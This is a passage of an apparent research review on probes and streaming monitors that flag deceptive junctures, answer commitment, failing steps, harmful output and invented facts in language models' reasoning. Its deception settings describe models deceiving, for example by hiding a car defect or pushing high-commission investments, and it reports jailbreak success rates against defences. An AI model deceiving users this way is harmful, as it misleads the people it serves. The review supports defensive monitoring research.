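| Investment Advisor | recommending the product with the highest commission, the lowest return and the highest risk |
| Car Sales | concealing a defect that the buyer asks about |
| Offer Negotiation | claiming to have a better job offer than the real one |

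The rule for Maze Guide is the least convincing, as the researchers acknowledge, because a guide that misreads the map also counts as deceptive.

Merrill and Srivastava call a jump towards deception (a rise of more than 0.3) a deceptive juncture. The share of deceptive traces with a juncture ranged from 16% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It varied even more between settings, with 81.8% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in Maze Guide and 2.0% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in Offer Negotiation. The first juncture came, on average, between 57% and 67% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model. A typical trace from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has 43 sentences, of which about 14 come after the juncture.

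Paid workers checked whether the junctures made sense to a reader. In one task, they read a short extract from a trace that would end in deception and predicted what the model would do. When the extract stopped just before the juncture, the majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases and found the rest unclear. When it included the juncture, that figure rose to 78.7%. In the other task, workers read the full reasoning and marked the first sentence where the decision became clear. About a third of responses were "no clear decision yet". When a majority chose a sentence, it matched the measured juncture in 96.8% of cases. Individual workers agreed with the measurement between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the model.

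Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four settings and tested them on the fifth, rotating through all five. The word-based classifiers use counts of single words and word pairs. The attention features describe how the last token divides its attention between the current sentence and earlier text, how concentrated that attention is, and how both have changed since the previous sentence. The combined classifier adds a compressed form of the activations. The scores are AUROC values.

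| Input | GPT-OSS-20B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the current sentence | 0.482 | 0.491 | 0.544 | 0.542 |
| Words of the whole prefix | 0.473 | 0.470 | 0.530 | 0.490 |
| Activations | 0.645 | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.653 |
| Attention features | 0.673 | 0.641 | 0.729 | 0.707 |
| Attention and activations | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.728 |

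The most useful attention features described where the attention goes. Features that describe how concentrated it is were less useful. Results were similar for junctures towards honesty, where attention features reached 0.660 to 0.711 and words reached at most 0.562.

This is the best evidence in the three studies that a probe can detect jumps as they occur, since the labels come from rollouts and the test setting is new. The poor results for word counts are not very surprising, because a classifier that has learned the vocabulary of card games and mazes can't be expected to recognise a false claim about a job offer. In the human checks, readers could usually see the decision in the sentence, so the text does contain the signal. A language model trained on the same labels, like the one Du and colleagues trained for mathematics, might therefore do much better than word counts.

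The comparison also doesn't rule out position as an explanation. Junctures tend to come late, and the share of attention that goes to the current sentence depends partly on how much text precedes it. A classifier given only the sentence number and prefix length would show how much of the 0.7 comes from position.

Even the probe with the highest score, an AUROC of 0.755, would be a weak alarm. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary sentences would catch about 25% of junctures and raise about two false alarms in a 43-sentence trace. Performance on complete traces could be better or worse, because the search described earlier measured only 14 or 15 prefixes per trace, many of them close to the largest jump.

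Merrill and Srivastava also tested whether the settings share an internal mechanism. They took prefixes that end just before a juncture and compared a deceptive next sentence with an honest one. Using only the card game, they identified the attention heads whose activations best accounted for the difference, between 0.8% and 8.3% of the total. They then replaced the activations of those heads with ones from the honest sentence. In the other four settings, this reduced the average probability per token of the deceptive sentence by 31–77%, depending on the model. Replacing the activations of random heads usually reduced it by less than 15%.

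So the heads that matter in a card game also matter in a negotiation, which makes it more plausible that a detector could transfer between them. But the experiment measured only the probability of one sentence, and the model could still deceive using different words. Scalena and colleagues also report good transfer to unseen reasoning tasks, but their probes detect how far the model has settled on an answer, which can be measured without rollouts by forcing the model to answer.

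## Can a live detector find the one step that decides the outcome?

In a 2026 study, Scalena and colleagues report that a probe can detect the sentence where a model settles on its answer, with detection rates above 90% in most settings. In another 2026 study, Subhnil and colleagues looked for the step at which a failing trace becomes unrecoverable, and none of their individual probes beat a rule that uses only the length of the trace. These results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the two groups looked for different events in different kinds of traces and scored the results differently.

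### The sentence where the answer settles

To force an answer after each sentence, Scalena and colleagues end the reasoning there and add the words "Therefore, the final answer is" for the model to complete. The model's confidence is the probability of the first token of its answer. The sentence with the largest rise in confidence is the commitment boundary:

i* = the sentence i with the largest value of p_i − p_{i−1}

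where p_i is the confidence after sentence i. If the forced-answer success rates in the five-sentence example stand in for confidence, the largest rise is from 0.30 to 0.85 at sentence 4. The boundary is therefore the sentence that calculates the overlap, one sentence after the influential one.

Confidence in the first token is misleading when two answers begin with the same token, as 49 and 420 can. The researchers discarded traces where this happened, about 9% of all traces but 57% of those that gemma-4-26B-A4B-it (Gemma below) generated for AIME 2025.

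The tests covered Gemma, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-14B on four datasets: MATH-500, AIME 2025, ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the dataset. Gemma reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

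The filter mentioned earlier, which favours a clear boundary, kept a trace only if the model was wrong without reasoning and the reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. Taken literally, this rule keeps mostly traces that end in a correct answer.

Their probe uses one layer's activations at the last token of each sentence. It combines the current sentence with recent ones, weighting some more than others, and assigns one of three labels: no confident answer yet, a confident answer that the model will later drop, or the final answer. It raises the alarm after assigning the "final answer" label twice in a row. The researchers trained the probe on MATH-500 and tested it on other MATH-500 questions and, without retraining, on the other three datasets.

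| Model | Test data | Detected | Early alarm | Missed | Exactly at boundary | Median delay | Tokens saved by stopping at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% | 27% | 9% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | other three | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% | 20–23% | 3–23% | 6–35% |
| Gemma | MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemma | other three | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% | 0–7% | 25–36% | 40–44% |
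| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 19% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | other three | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% | 4–25% | 5–47% | 13–55% |

### What counts as a detection

The caption to these results defines a detection as an alarm within two sentences after the boundary, the same definition given earlier for this study, but the figures don't fit that definition.

The unit of the delays is unclear, but the main text describes them as fractions of the trace, which fits the numbers. Gemma reaches the boundary 13–23% of the way through the trace, and adding its 30% delay and 55% saving on MATH-500 to that gives about 100%.

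If the delays are fractions of the trace, most of the detections can't have come within two sentences of the boundary. On each of the three unfamiliar datasets, the probe for Gemma detected at least 98% of boundaries, with a median delay of at least 25% of the trace. Two sentences would be that much of a trace only if it had eight sentences or fewer, which is hardly plausible for competition mathematics and logic puzzles.

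Any alarm at or after the boundary probably counts as a detection in this study, however late it comes. In the appendix's comparison of many probe versions, the detected, early and missed shares add up to about 100% in nearly every row, which leaves no separate share for late alarms. The "two" in the caption may refer to the two consecutive labels that trigger an alarm.

Under that rule, a detector that always waited until the last sentence would detect 100% of boundaries with no early alarms. The detection rate therefore mostly shows that the probe rarely fires too soon. How promptly it fires depends on the model. For gpt-oss-20b, the delay is 9% of the trace, which is only one to four sentences, since its median trace length on MATH-500 ranges from about 250 to 900 tokens depending on how many answers the model considers. Qwen3-14B writes another 19% of the trace before the alarm, and Gemma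 writes another 30%.

Another problem with Gemma's MATH-500 row is that its detected, early and missed shares add up to 103%. The appendix lists 95% detected, 5% early and none missed for the version of the probe that the researchers say they selected. The paper's headline saving of "up to 55%" appears in two places, this row and Qwen3-14B's best result on an unfamiliar dataset.

Despite these problems, the probe detects more than position. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first "final answer" label saved 39% of the reasoning tokens and kept 89% of the model's full accuracy. Waiting for five labels in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. Cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length saved as many tokens but gave lower accuracy.

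### The step after which success is out of reach

Subhnil and colleagues study only traces that end in a wrong answer, and they use rollouts instead of forced answers. They define the failing step as the first one after which the estimated continuation value never rises above 0.1 again. This gives three types of failure.

| Type of failure | Success rate above 0.1 | Share, 4B model | Share, 8B model |
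|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | at no point | 56% | 53% |
| Lost at one step | until partway through | 39% | 38% |
| Near miss | right to the end | 5% | 9% |

These traces usually fail less suddenly than "lost at one step" suggests. In most of them, the best success rate still to come was already low just before the failing step, and only in some was it above 0.25. The failing step is where the last realistic chance disappears, and the largest loss may have come much earlier. A fall from 0.20 to 0.08 can mark the failing step, although it is far too small to count as a jump in Merrill and Srivastava's study of deception.

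The team's main probe, trained on final labels, estimates the probability that the answer will be correct. They counted a failed trace as missed if this estimate was 0.5 or higher at the last step. For the 8B model, the probe missed 81% of traces lost at one step, 80% of capability gaps and 47% of near misses. For the 4B model, the figures were 71%, 72% and 49%.

The cutoff accounts for much of the 81% miss rate. About 83% of the 8B model's traces were correct, so a well-calibrated probe with no information about individual traces would score every trace 0.83, which is above the cutoff, and miss every failure. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but also flag more correct traces. The miss rate doesn't measure whether the probe can locate the failing step, because it uses only the score at the end of the trace.

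The difference in scores between failure types depends on how the researchers train the probe. For the 8B model, one probe scored a trace lost at one step higher than a near miss 76% of the time. A second probe, trained on the rollout success rates of failed traces, did so only 40% of the time. Both probes use the same activations, but their training differs in more than the labels, so the labels may not be the only reason for the reversal.

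### Probes against a rule based on length

The length rule uses a single fraction f to predict the failing step of a trace with L steps:

predicted step = f × (L − 1), rounded to a whole number

With f = 0.75, it would pick step 15 in a trace of 21 steps. The researchers fitted f on problems outside the test set and counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps of the failing step. The table gives the share of correct predictions for probes that use only activations as input.

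| Probe | Model | Probe correct | Length rule correct | Runs in which the probe won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to point to the failing step | 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |
| The same design, tested on a separate set of 818 traces | 4B | 42.9% | 44.6% | 0 of 5 |
| Trained on rollout success rates | 4B | 36.4% | 48.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Trained on rollout success rates | 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |
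| Trained on final labels | 4B | 30.4% | 48.1% | 0 of 5 |

The gap in the first row is smaller than "0 of 10" makes it look. The difference is 0.6 percentage points (95% interval from 2.6 points worse to 1.4 points better). All ten runs used the same test traces, so they are not ten independent tests. The average of five pointing probes beat the length rule by 2.6 points (0.2 to 5.0). With a different weighting in training, the average was 1.7 points ahead, which could be chance.

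The pointing probe also didn't simply learn the length rule. The probe alone found the failing step in roughly 17% of traces, and the length rule alone found it in about as many. At least one of them was correct in about 64% of traces. Some of those extra hits would occur by chance, but the probe may contain useful information that its overall score doesn't show.

None of these tests measured live detection. The pointing probe had access to the completed trace. The probe trained on rollout rates also used later steps to score earlier ones. The probe trained on final labels scored each step from the text so far, but the researchers took the largest drop in its score as its prediction, which can't be identified until the trace ends.

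The pointing probe had access to the whole trace, so missing future text can't explain its poor results. A live detector would have only a prefix, which may not determine where the failing step is. This makes the results more discouraging for live detection of this particular event.

The probe trained on rollout rates also had a larger mean absolute error than a rule that always predicts a success rate of zero (0.123 compared with 0.104 for the 4B model). This is weaker evidence against the probe than it seems, because the probe was trained to predict averages, and a probe that does so perfectly can still have a larger absolute error than the rule. For example, if 80% of the measured rates are 0 and the other 20% are 0.5, predicting the correct average of 0.1 everywhere gives a mean absolute error of 0.16, while predicting 0 gives 0.10.

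### Finding the failing step with rollouts

The researchers replayed a search on stored rollouts for 818 of the 4B model's failed traces. The search checks every second step, then repeatedly halves the interval in which the rate falls to 0.1 or below and stays there. It came within two steps of the failing step in 80.4% of traces and checked an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace. With four or eight rollouts at each prefix, that would average about 26 or 53 rollouts per trace. Each rollout was limited to 4,096 tokens, so the average total is at most about 220,000 tokens per trace.

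Part of that agreement arises because the search and the labels use the same rollouts. Suppose a prefix has a true success rate of 0.02, but one of its eight rollouts happens to succeed. The measured rate is then 0.125, so the label places the failing step too late in the trace. The search makes the same error because it uses the same rollouts. If it used new rollouts from that prefix, they would probably all fail, and the search would then disagree with the label.

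The agreement between labels based on a few rollouts and labels based on more is a better guide to how well a search with new rollouts would do. It was 0.64 with 8 rollouts and 0.75 with 16. If the best possible score is roughly in that range, the pointing probe's 46% is closer to it than it appears, though the length rule is equally close.

### What activations reveal before the text does

Other research supports the claim that a probe can often predict a model's answer long before the model writes it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. Its probe combines the activations of every token so far, using learned weights, to predict which option the model will finally choose. The paper compared the probe with forced answers and with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that had access only to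 the text.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests factual recall, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 88% accuracy across all positions in the reasoning. In 215 of 522 traces, it gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. These traces probably have no commitment boundary within the reasoning, because the model's choice was already predictable from the question. On the much harder GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together as DeepSeek-R1 reasoned.

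Boppana and colleagues interpret the early gap on MMLU-Redux as performative reasoning, in which the model keeps writing out its deliberation after it has become confident. But the monitor's instructions contributed to the gap, because they barred it from solving the question itself and required it to answer "N/A" unless the text showed a clear preference. A reader allowed to solve an easy question could often have predicted the model's answer at once too.

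The probe's confidence did not reliably show where in the text the model revised its reasoning. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 4.5% of steps in DeepSeek-R1's less confident MMLU-Redux traces and 2.0% in the consistently confident ones. These rates differ, but not by enough to support the abstract's claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts. Reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten-step window after a shift in the probe's prediction as in other stretches, but that pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond and changed substantially with the size of the window.

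In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be right, rather than what the answer would be. They divided traces into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract the intermediate answer from each chunk and grade it. A small probe then predicted the grade from the activations at the chunk's last token. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on logic puzzles.

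They also tested how early in a chunk the signal appears, using the same model on MATH. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% at the halfway point, 74% just before the end, and peaked at 79% at the end. After the early signal, the next large improvement came only as the answer appeared. Much of the early signal may reflect the problem's difficulty, which stays the same throughout the trace and so can't reveal where the reasoning went wrong.

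A probe's threshold may also not carry over to new problems. When Zhang and colleagues applied the MATH probe to AIME, its AUROC was still 0.76, but its average calibration error rose to 0.28, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME. The MATH probe could still rank answers fairly well, but an alarm set to sound below a predicted 50% chance of success would no longer reliably identify answers whose actual chance was below 50%.

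These results are consistent with the AUROC of 0.81 that Subhnil and colleagues report for predicting whether a trace will end correctly. In all three studies, the activations contain useful information about the outcome. It is harder for a detector to use that information to locate a single step.

### Why the two results differ

One explanation is that commitment lasts, which gives a detector time to accumulate evidence, while an error is momentary. The late alarms in the commitment study fit this explanation, since only 4–27% of alarms on MATH-500 came exactly at the boundary.

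But the failing step also begins a lasting state, because success stays out of reach for the rest of the trace. The activations seem to reflect this state less clearly than they reflect a settled answer. After settling on an answer, a model continues to use it and often restates it, whereas a fatal mistake usually gives the model no reason to treat the rest of its work differently. This would explain why the main probe's estimate hardly fell at the failing steps after adjusting for position, and why it still rated most of those traces as likely successes at the end.

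In the five-sentence example, suppose the model skips the overlap at sentence 3 and writes "That makes 25 + 16 = 41 numbers." At that sentence, the model commits to 41 and its chance of reaching 33 falls to 0.06. A commitment probe could detect that the model has committed to an answer, but it would give the same signal if that answer were 33.

Label noise also makes the failing step harder to find. Forced answers have no sampling noise because they are always the most probable answer. With eight rollouts, however, a single success gives a rate of 0.125, which is enough to count a prefix as recoverable. A prefix with a true rate of 0.05 gets at least one success about 34% of the time. If a trace stays at 0.05 for a long stretch, the label will fall just after the last lucky success, which tends to be late because each prefix is another chance for one. Rechecking a prefix with 16 rollouts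 only reduces the probability to about 19%. This noise would hurt the probes and push the labels towards the end of the trace, which is the part the length rule picks.

Subhnil and colleagues also consider label noise the more important of two limitations. The other is that they stored activations from the wrong positions, up to 512 tokens too early. For about half the traces, the activations meant to represent the last step came from an earlier one. They didn't repeat the tests with corrected positions.

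Even without that error, their probes would have used only one token to represent each step of at least 400 tokens. Scalena and colleagues used one token per sentence, and Boppana and colleagues used every token. When Boppana and colleagues tried a simple probe on single tokens, accuracy fell from 88% to 32%, not far above the 25% expected by chance with four options. This suggests that information about the coming answer is concentrated at certain tokens. Information about a failing step could be too, in which case a probe that reads one token per step would often miss it.

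The scoring rules can make either task look easy. The two-step tolerance used for the failing step would cover most or all of a typical MATH-500 trace by gpt-oss-20b, so nearly any guess about the commitment boundary would count as correct. If any alarm at or after the failing step counted as a detection, a detector that always raised an alarm at the last step would get credit for detecting every failing step.

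The two studies also compare their probes with different baselines. The commitment probe did better than cutting every trace at a fixed fraction of its length, so position doesn't explain its success. But Scalena and colleagues didn't compare it with a classifier that uses only the text, which might recognise commitment from a sentence such as "So the answer is 33". On DeepSeek-R1's GPQA-Diamond traces, where the answer emerged gradually, the text-only monitor improved at nearly the same rate as the probe. For difficult problems, where a commitment boundary is most likely to exist, much of the probe's signal may therefore also be available in the text.

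## What is early detection worth to a monitor?

A detector that works while the model is writing gives a monitor (the person or program overseeing the model) options that are gone once the output is finished. The monitor can stop a response before the user reads the harmful part, or pause an agent before it takes an irreversible action, such as making a payment or deleting a database. It can send a doubtful passage to a slower, more expensive check. It can also abandon a hopeless attempt and save the remaining tokens.

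An alarm that locates an influential sentence also lets the monitor resume generation from just before that sentence instead of discarding the whole attempt. If the sentence raised the chance of a harmful answer from 0.10 to 0.80, going back returns the chance to 0.10.

Each of these options has a deadline, and acting well before it saves tokens but prevents no further harm. If a chat service displays text as the model writes it, the detector must act before the first harmful passage appears. If the service hides the reasoning and shows only the answer, the detector can wait until the reasoning ends. For an agent, the deadline is just before the action runs. Deceptive junctures typically come about 60% of the way through the reasoning, so an alarm several sentences late could still be in time to block the answer.

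### Harm prevented minus the cost of false stops

The expected value of a detector, per output, is

value = π · r · s · H − (1 − π) · f · C

where π is the share of outputs that would cause harm, r the share of those that the detector catches, and s the share of the harm that is still preventable when the alarm sounds. H is the cost of one harmful output, f the share of harmless outputs that the detector stops, and C the cost of stopping one.

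Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and that a harmful output costs 100 times as much as a false stop. An early detector catches 70% of the harmful outputs and stops 3% of the harmless ones. A late detector, which waits for the finished text, catches 95% and stops only 0.5%. The table compares them in two situations, using the cost of one false stop as the unit. (All the figures are invented.)

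| Situation | Detector | Harm still preventable | Harm prevented | Cost of false stops | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user reads the text as it appears | early | 90% | 6,300 | 297 | 6,003 |
| The user reads the text as it appears | late | 20% | 1,900 | 50 | 1,850 |
| The model drafts an email, sent only when complete | early | 100% | 7,000 | 297 | 6,703 |
| The model drafts an email, sent only when complete | late | 100% | 9,500 | 50 | 9,450 |

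With the same two detectors, the early, less accurate one does much better than the late one in the first situation and worse in the second. In the first situation, the late detector would do better if it could still prevent about 64% of the harm, for example because the service held back each paragraph until a check had finished.

If only one output in 10,000 is harmful, both detectors do more harm than good in the first situation. The early one prevents 63 units of harm but causes 300 through false stops, and the late one prevents 19 but causes 50. The early detector could still be worth running if its alarm triggered a check instead of a stop. If a reliable check does a twentieth as much harm as a false stop, the harm from false alarms falls from 300 units to 15.

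### Classifiers that score text as it streams

Streaming classifiers already score a response after each token or sentence and can stop it partway through. Most of them detect harmful content rather than the step that led to it.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested whether such a classifier acts soon enough against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers cut each blocked response at the token where the classifier's score first passed its threshold, then had a language model judge whether the text up to that point was harmful. It was judged harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the roughly 10,000 jailbreak attempts. Those attempts include ones that a separate classifier blocked before the model wrote anything, so the share was higher among the responses that the streaming classifier stopped.

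Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a classifier called StreamGuard to predict something close to the continuation value for harm. For each prefix, they sampled 16 continuations, scored each for harm with another classifier, and used the average score as the label. The opening "To build a bomb, first you must" gives no instructions yet, but its likely continuations do, so it gets a high score. The continuations came from four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, so the score reflects what those models would write next, which may differ from what the monitored model would write.

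The next table compares StreamGuard with two versions of Qwen3Guard, all with 8 billion parameters. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of harmful responses caught.

| Classifier | Average F1 | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, reading the finished response | 83.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 80.4 | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
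| StreamGuard | 81.9 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

Scoring the text as it streams lowers F1 by 2 to 3 points. The false-alarm rates are for harmless responses worded like unsafe ones, so the rates on ordinary responses are probably lower.

All 813 responses in the timing test are unsafe, and an alarm counts as on time if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence. A classifier that raised an alarm at the first word of every response would therefore score 100%. In 91% of the responses, the first sentence is already unsafe, so the test provides very little evidence about responses that turn harmful partway through.

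StreamGuard's results with different training labels also show that earlier alarms bring more false alarms. When Kavumba and colleagues based the labels on the most harmful of the 16 continuations instead of the average, on-time alarms rose to 95.1% and false alarms to 6.8%. With the least harmful one, they fell to 82.5% and 4.1%. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) controls the same trade-off with a single number, k. It stops the response at the k-th token it scores as harmful, so a smaller k means fewer misses and more false alarms.

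Speed is not a serious obstacle to early detection. The classifiers that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. Even the slowest took slightly less time than Llama-3-8B takes to generate one token, and less than a tenth of the time Llama-3-70B takes.

Saving tokens is a minor benefit in this setting. *SentGuard* (2026), which scores each sentence, saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe response, depending on the benchmark. If 1% of responses are unsafe, the average saving across all responses is fewer than five tokens.

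A monitor can also check the hidden reasoning. *SFCoT* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scored each reasoning step of Qwen3-8B, stopped the model at clearly unsafe steps, and rewrote doubtful ones if their safety scores varied too much between paraphrases. Jailbreaks succeeded 59% of the time without protection, 45% with a filter on the final output, and 12% with the step-by-step check. The test used only 195 prompts and one model. It also doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the two defences used different classifiers and only the step-by-step check could rewrite text. Running the same scorer on the complete reasoning, before releasing the answer, would show how much of the gain came from acting early.

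The step-by-step check also lowered average accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks from 78.8% to 71.9%. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak attempt and the output filter doesn't lower accuracy. By the value formula, the check is better than the filter only if one successful jailbreak does more damage than about 210 failed ordinary tasks.

### Catching invented facts

A monitor needs to catch invented facts almost immediately, because a reader may believe a false name or date as soon as it appears. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained linear probes to score each token as the model writes. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. Training a small number of additional weights inside the model along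 with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90.

Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a threshold that flags 5% of genuine names would catch about 19% of invented ones with semantic entropy, 48% with the linear probe and 57% with the additional weights. The probes do clearly better, but they would still miss close to half of the invented names.

Names and dates suit live detection because they have clear boundaries. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a whole claim often can't be checked until the sentence is complete. In "Marie Curie won the prize in 1911 for discovering penicillin", every name and date is real, and the claim becomes false only at the last word.

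A monitor can also respond to an alarm by having the model correct its output. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one pair of probes to find invented names during generation and another pair to grade the model's attempt to correct or retract them. This makes false alarms less harmful, since a needless correction usually does less damage than a blocked response.

### Does an early forecast detect influence or only read the prompt?

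Forecasts of whether a model will refuse a harmful request can be fairly accurate long before it responds. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) studied reasoning models that had become less likely to refuse because of fine-tuning on mathematics and science. They gave the models harmful requests, cut the reasoning after each sentence, had the model respond immediately, and recorded whether the response was safe. A linear probe then predicted whether it was safe from the last layer's activations at the end of the sentence.

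They compared the probe with several methods that use only the reasoning text, including GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model trained on the same labels, and classifiers of harmful text. The table shows the best of these text methods for each model on StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests. PR-AUC summarises precision and recall over all alarm thresholds, while F1 depends on a single threshold.

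| Model | F1, probe | F1, best text method | PR-AUC, probe | PR-AUC, best text method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe has a higher F1 than the text-based methods for all five models. Its PR-AUC is clearly higher for two models, about the same for two and lower for one. Part of its lead in F1 therefore probably comes from a better threshold. The probe learned from examples how often each model refuses, while the classifiers of harmful text used a fixed threshold designed for another task. The abstract's claim that the probe significantly outperforms all text-based methods is too strong.

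Seven graduate students also tried the task on 60 examples. Those who had studied 100 labelled examples averaged an F1 of 52, and those who had not studied them averaged 57. The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, did better than both groups.

The probe was tested on two versions of the 7B model, with budgets of 500 and 4,000 reasoning tokens. Its F1 rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Random guessing scores about 27, so the probe had nearly half of its final advantage over guessing before the reasoning began. Chan and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs about half of the reasoning to predict reliably.

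*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) suggests that the prompt matters even more. A probe trained on the activations at the first token of the reasoning in four open models predicted, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, whether the model would eventually refuse. A classifier that used only the identity of that token stayed close to chance, so the information came from the prompt rather than from the word the model had written.

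They also compared each model's behaviour with and without reasoning, using 32 responses per prompt in each condition. The majority label, refusal or compliance, stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where reasoning reduced harmful compliance, it also increased refusals of harmless requests, and where it reduced those refusals, it increased harmful compliance.

The reasoning can still contain influential sentences, because a prompt can keep its majority label while individual traces end differently. If a model refuses a request in 60% of attempts, V₀(1 − V₀) is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25, so writing the output must change V substantially in a typical trace. The number of prompts with intermediate refusal rates would be more informative than the number that keep their label.

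Ri and colleagues also report that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20% of the reasoning. They cut traces at that point, sampled eight responses from each prefix, and found that the responses mostly agreed. Their measure of disagreement, 4q(1 − q) for a refusal rate q, averaged less than 0.2 in every model. If the samples had been full rollouts, the squared changes in V after the cut would sum to less than 0.05 on average, which allows at most about 0.6 jumps of 0.3 per trace. But the paper describes the model as responding straight after the cut, without continuing its reasoning. The refusal rate of these forced responses, unlike V, can drift predictably as the reasoning continues, so the result doesn't establish that later reasoning has little effect.

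The same caution applies to their test of individual passages. They looked for places where the text switched between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, and sampled 100 responses before and after each switch. Only 15–34% of traces contained a switch, and 71–92% of the switches had no significant effect on the response. About three quarters occurred when one outcome already had a probability of at least 95%. A monitor that raised an alarm at every switch would usually be wrong. Still, the models averaged 0.09 to 0.19 effective switches per trace, so some sentences do seem to affect the response.

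A forecast made at the first token of the reasoning estimates V₀, the risk that comes with the prompt. A monitor can use that estimate to block a request or choose a stricter check, but not to find an influential sentence, because the model hasn't written one yet. Chan and colleagues found that the probe's forecasts improved later in the reasoning. Influential sentences could explain that improvement, but the score is pooled over many prompts, so it doesn't show whether the probe can distinguish two attempts at the same prompt.

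### Predicting that an agent will fail

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for agents, using collections in which the same agent attempted the same task several times. Published detectors of agent failure often have reported AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94, and the researchers suspected that much of this performance came from recognising hard tasks.

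In one of their examples, an agent attempted two programming tasks from the Django web framework ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each attempt by its task's failure rate, without observing the attempt, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50 because all ten scores are equal.

In general, the pooled figure is a weighted average:

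pooled AUROC = w · (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) · (AUROC across tasks)

where w is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same model and task. In their data, w was at most 0.0007, so the pooled figure says almost nothing about distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one. The results below come from 80,036 programming runs by three Llama 3 models.

| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within tasks |
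|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| The task's failure rate, without observing the run | 0.95 | 0.50 |

In a second collection of 67,074 runs by a stronger model, the figure within tasks stayed at about 0.50 even after 20 turns. Early probes on activations were also weak.

The team then calculated when stopping runs early would let an agent solve more tasks with a fixed number of tokens. They replayed recorded runs and stopped those that a simulated detector flagged after five turns. Stopping helped only if the detector's AUROC within tasks was at least 0.84 to 0.93. Using estimates of difficulty to choose which tasks to attempt worked better than stopping runs.

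That threshold applies when the goal is to save tokens. A false stop ends a run that might have solved the task, while correctly stopping a run saves only the tokens it had left to generate. If a failed run could delete someone's files, H is much larger relative to C, and a considerably weaker detector could be worth using.

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes can predict an agent's failure from the first round of interaction. The system checks the agent at several early rounds, with thresholds set so that a chosen share of eventually successful runs passes every check. With that share at 90%, it saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much compute as the best single check. The probes may mostly recognise hard tasks, but the system would still save compute, because it can stop a failing run without knowing which step caused the failure.

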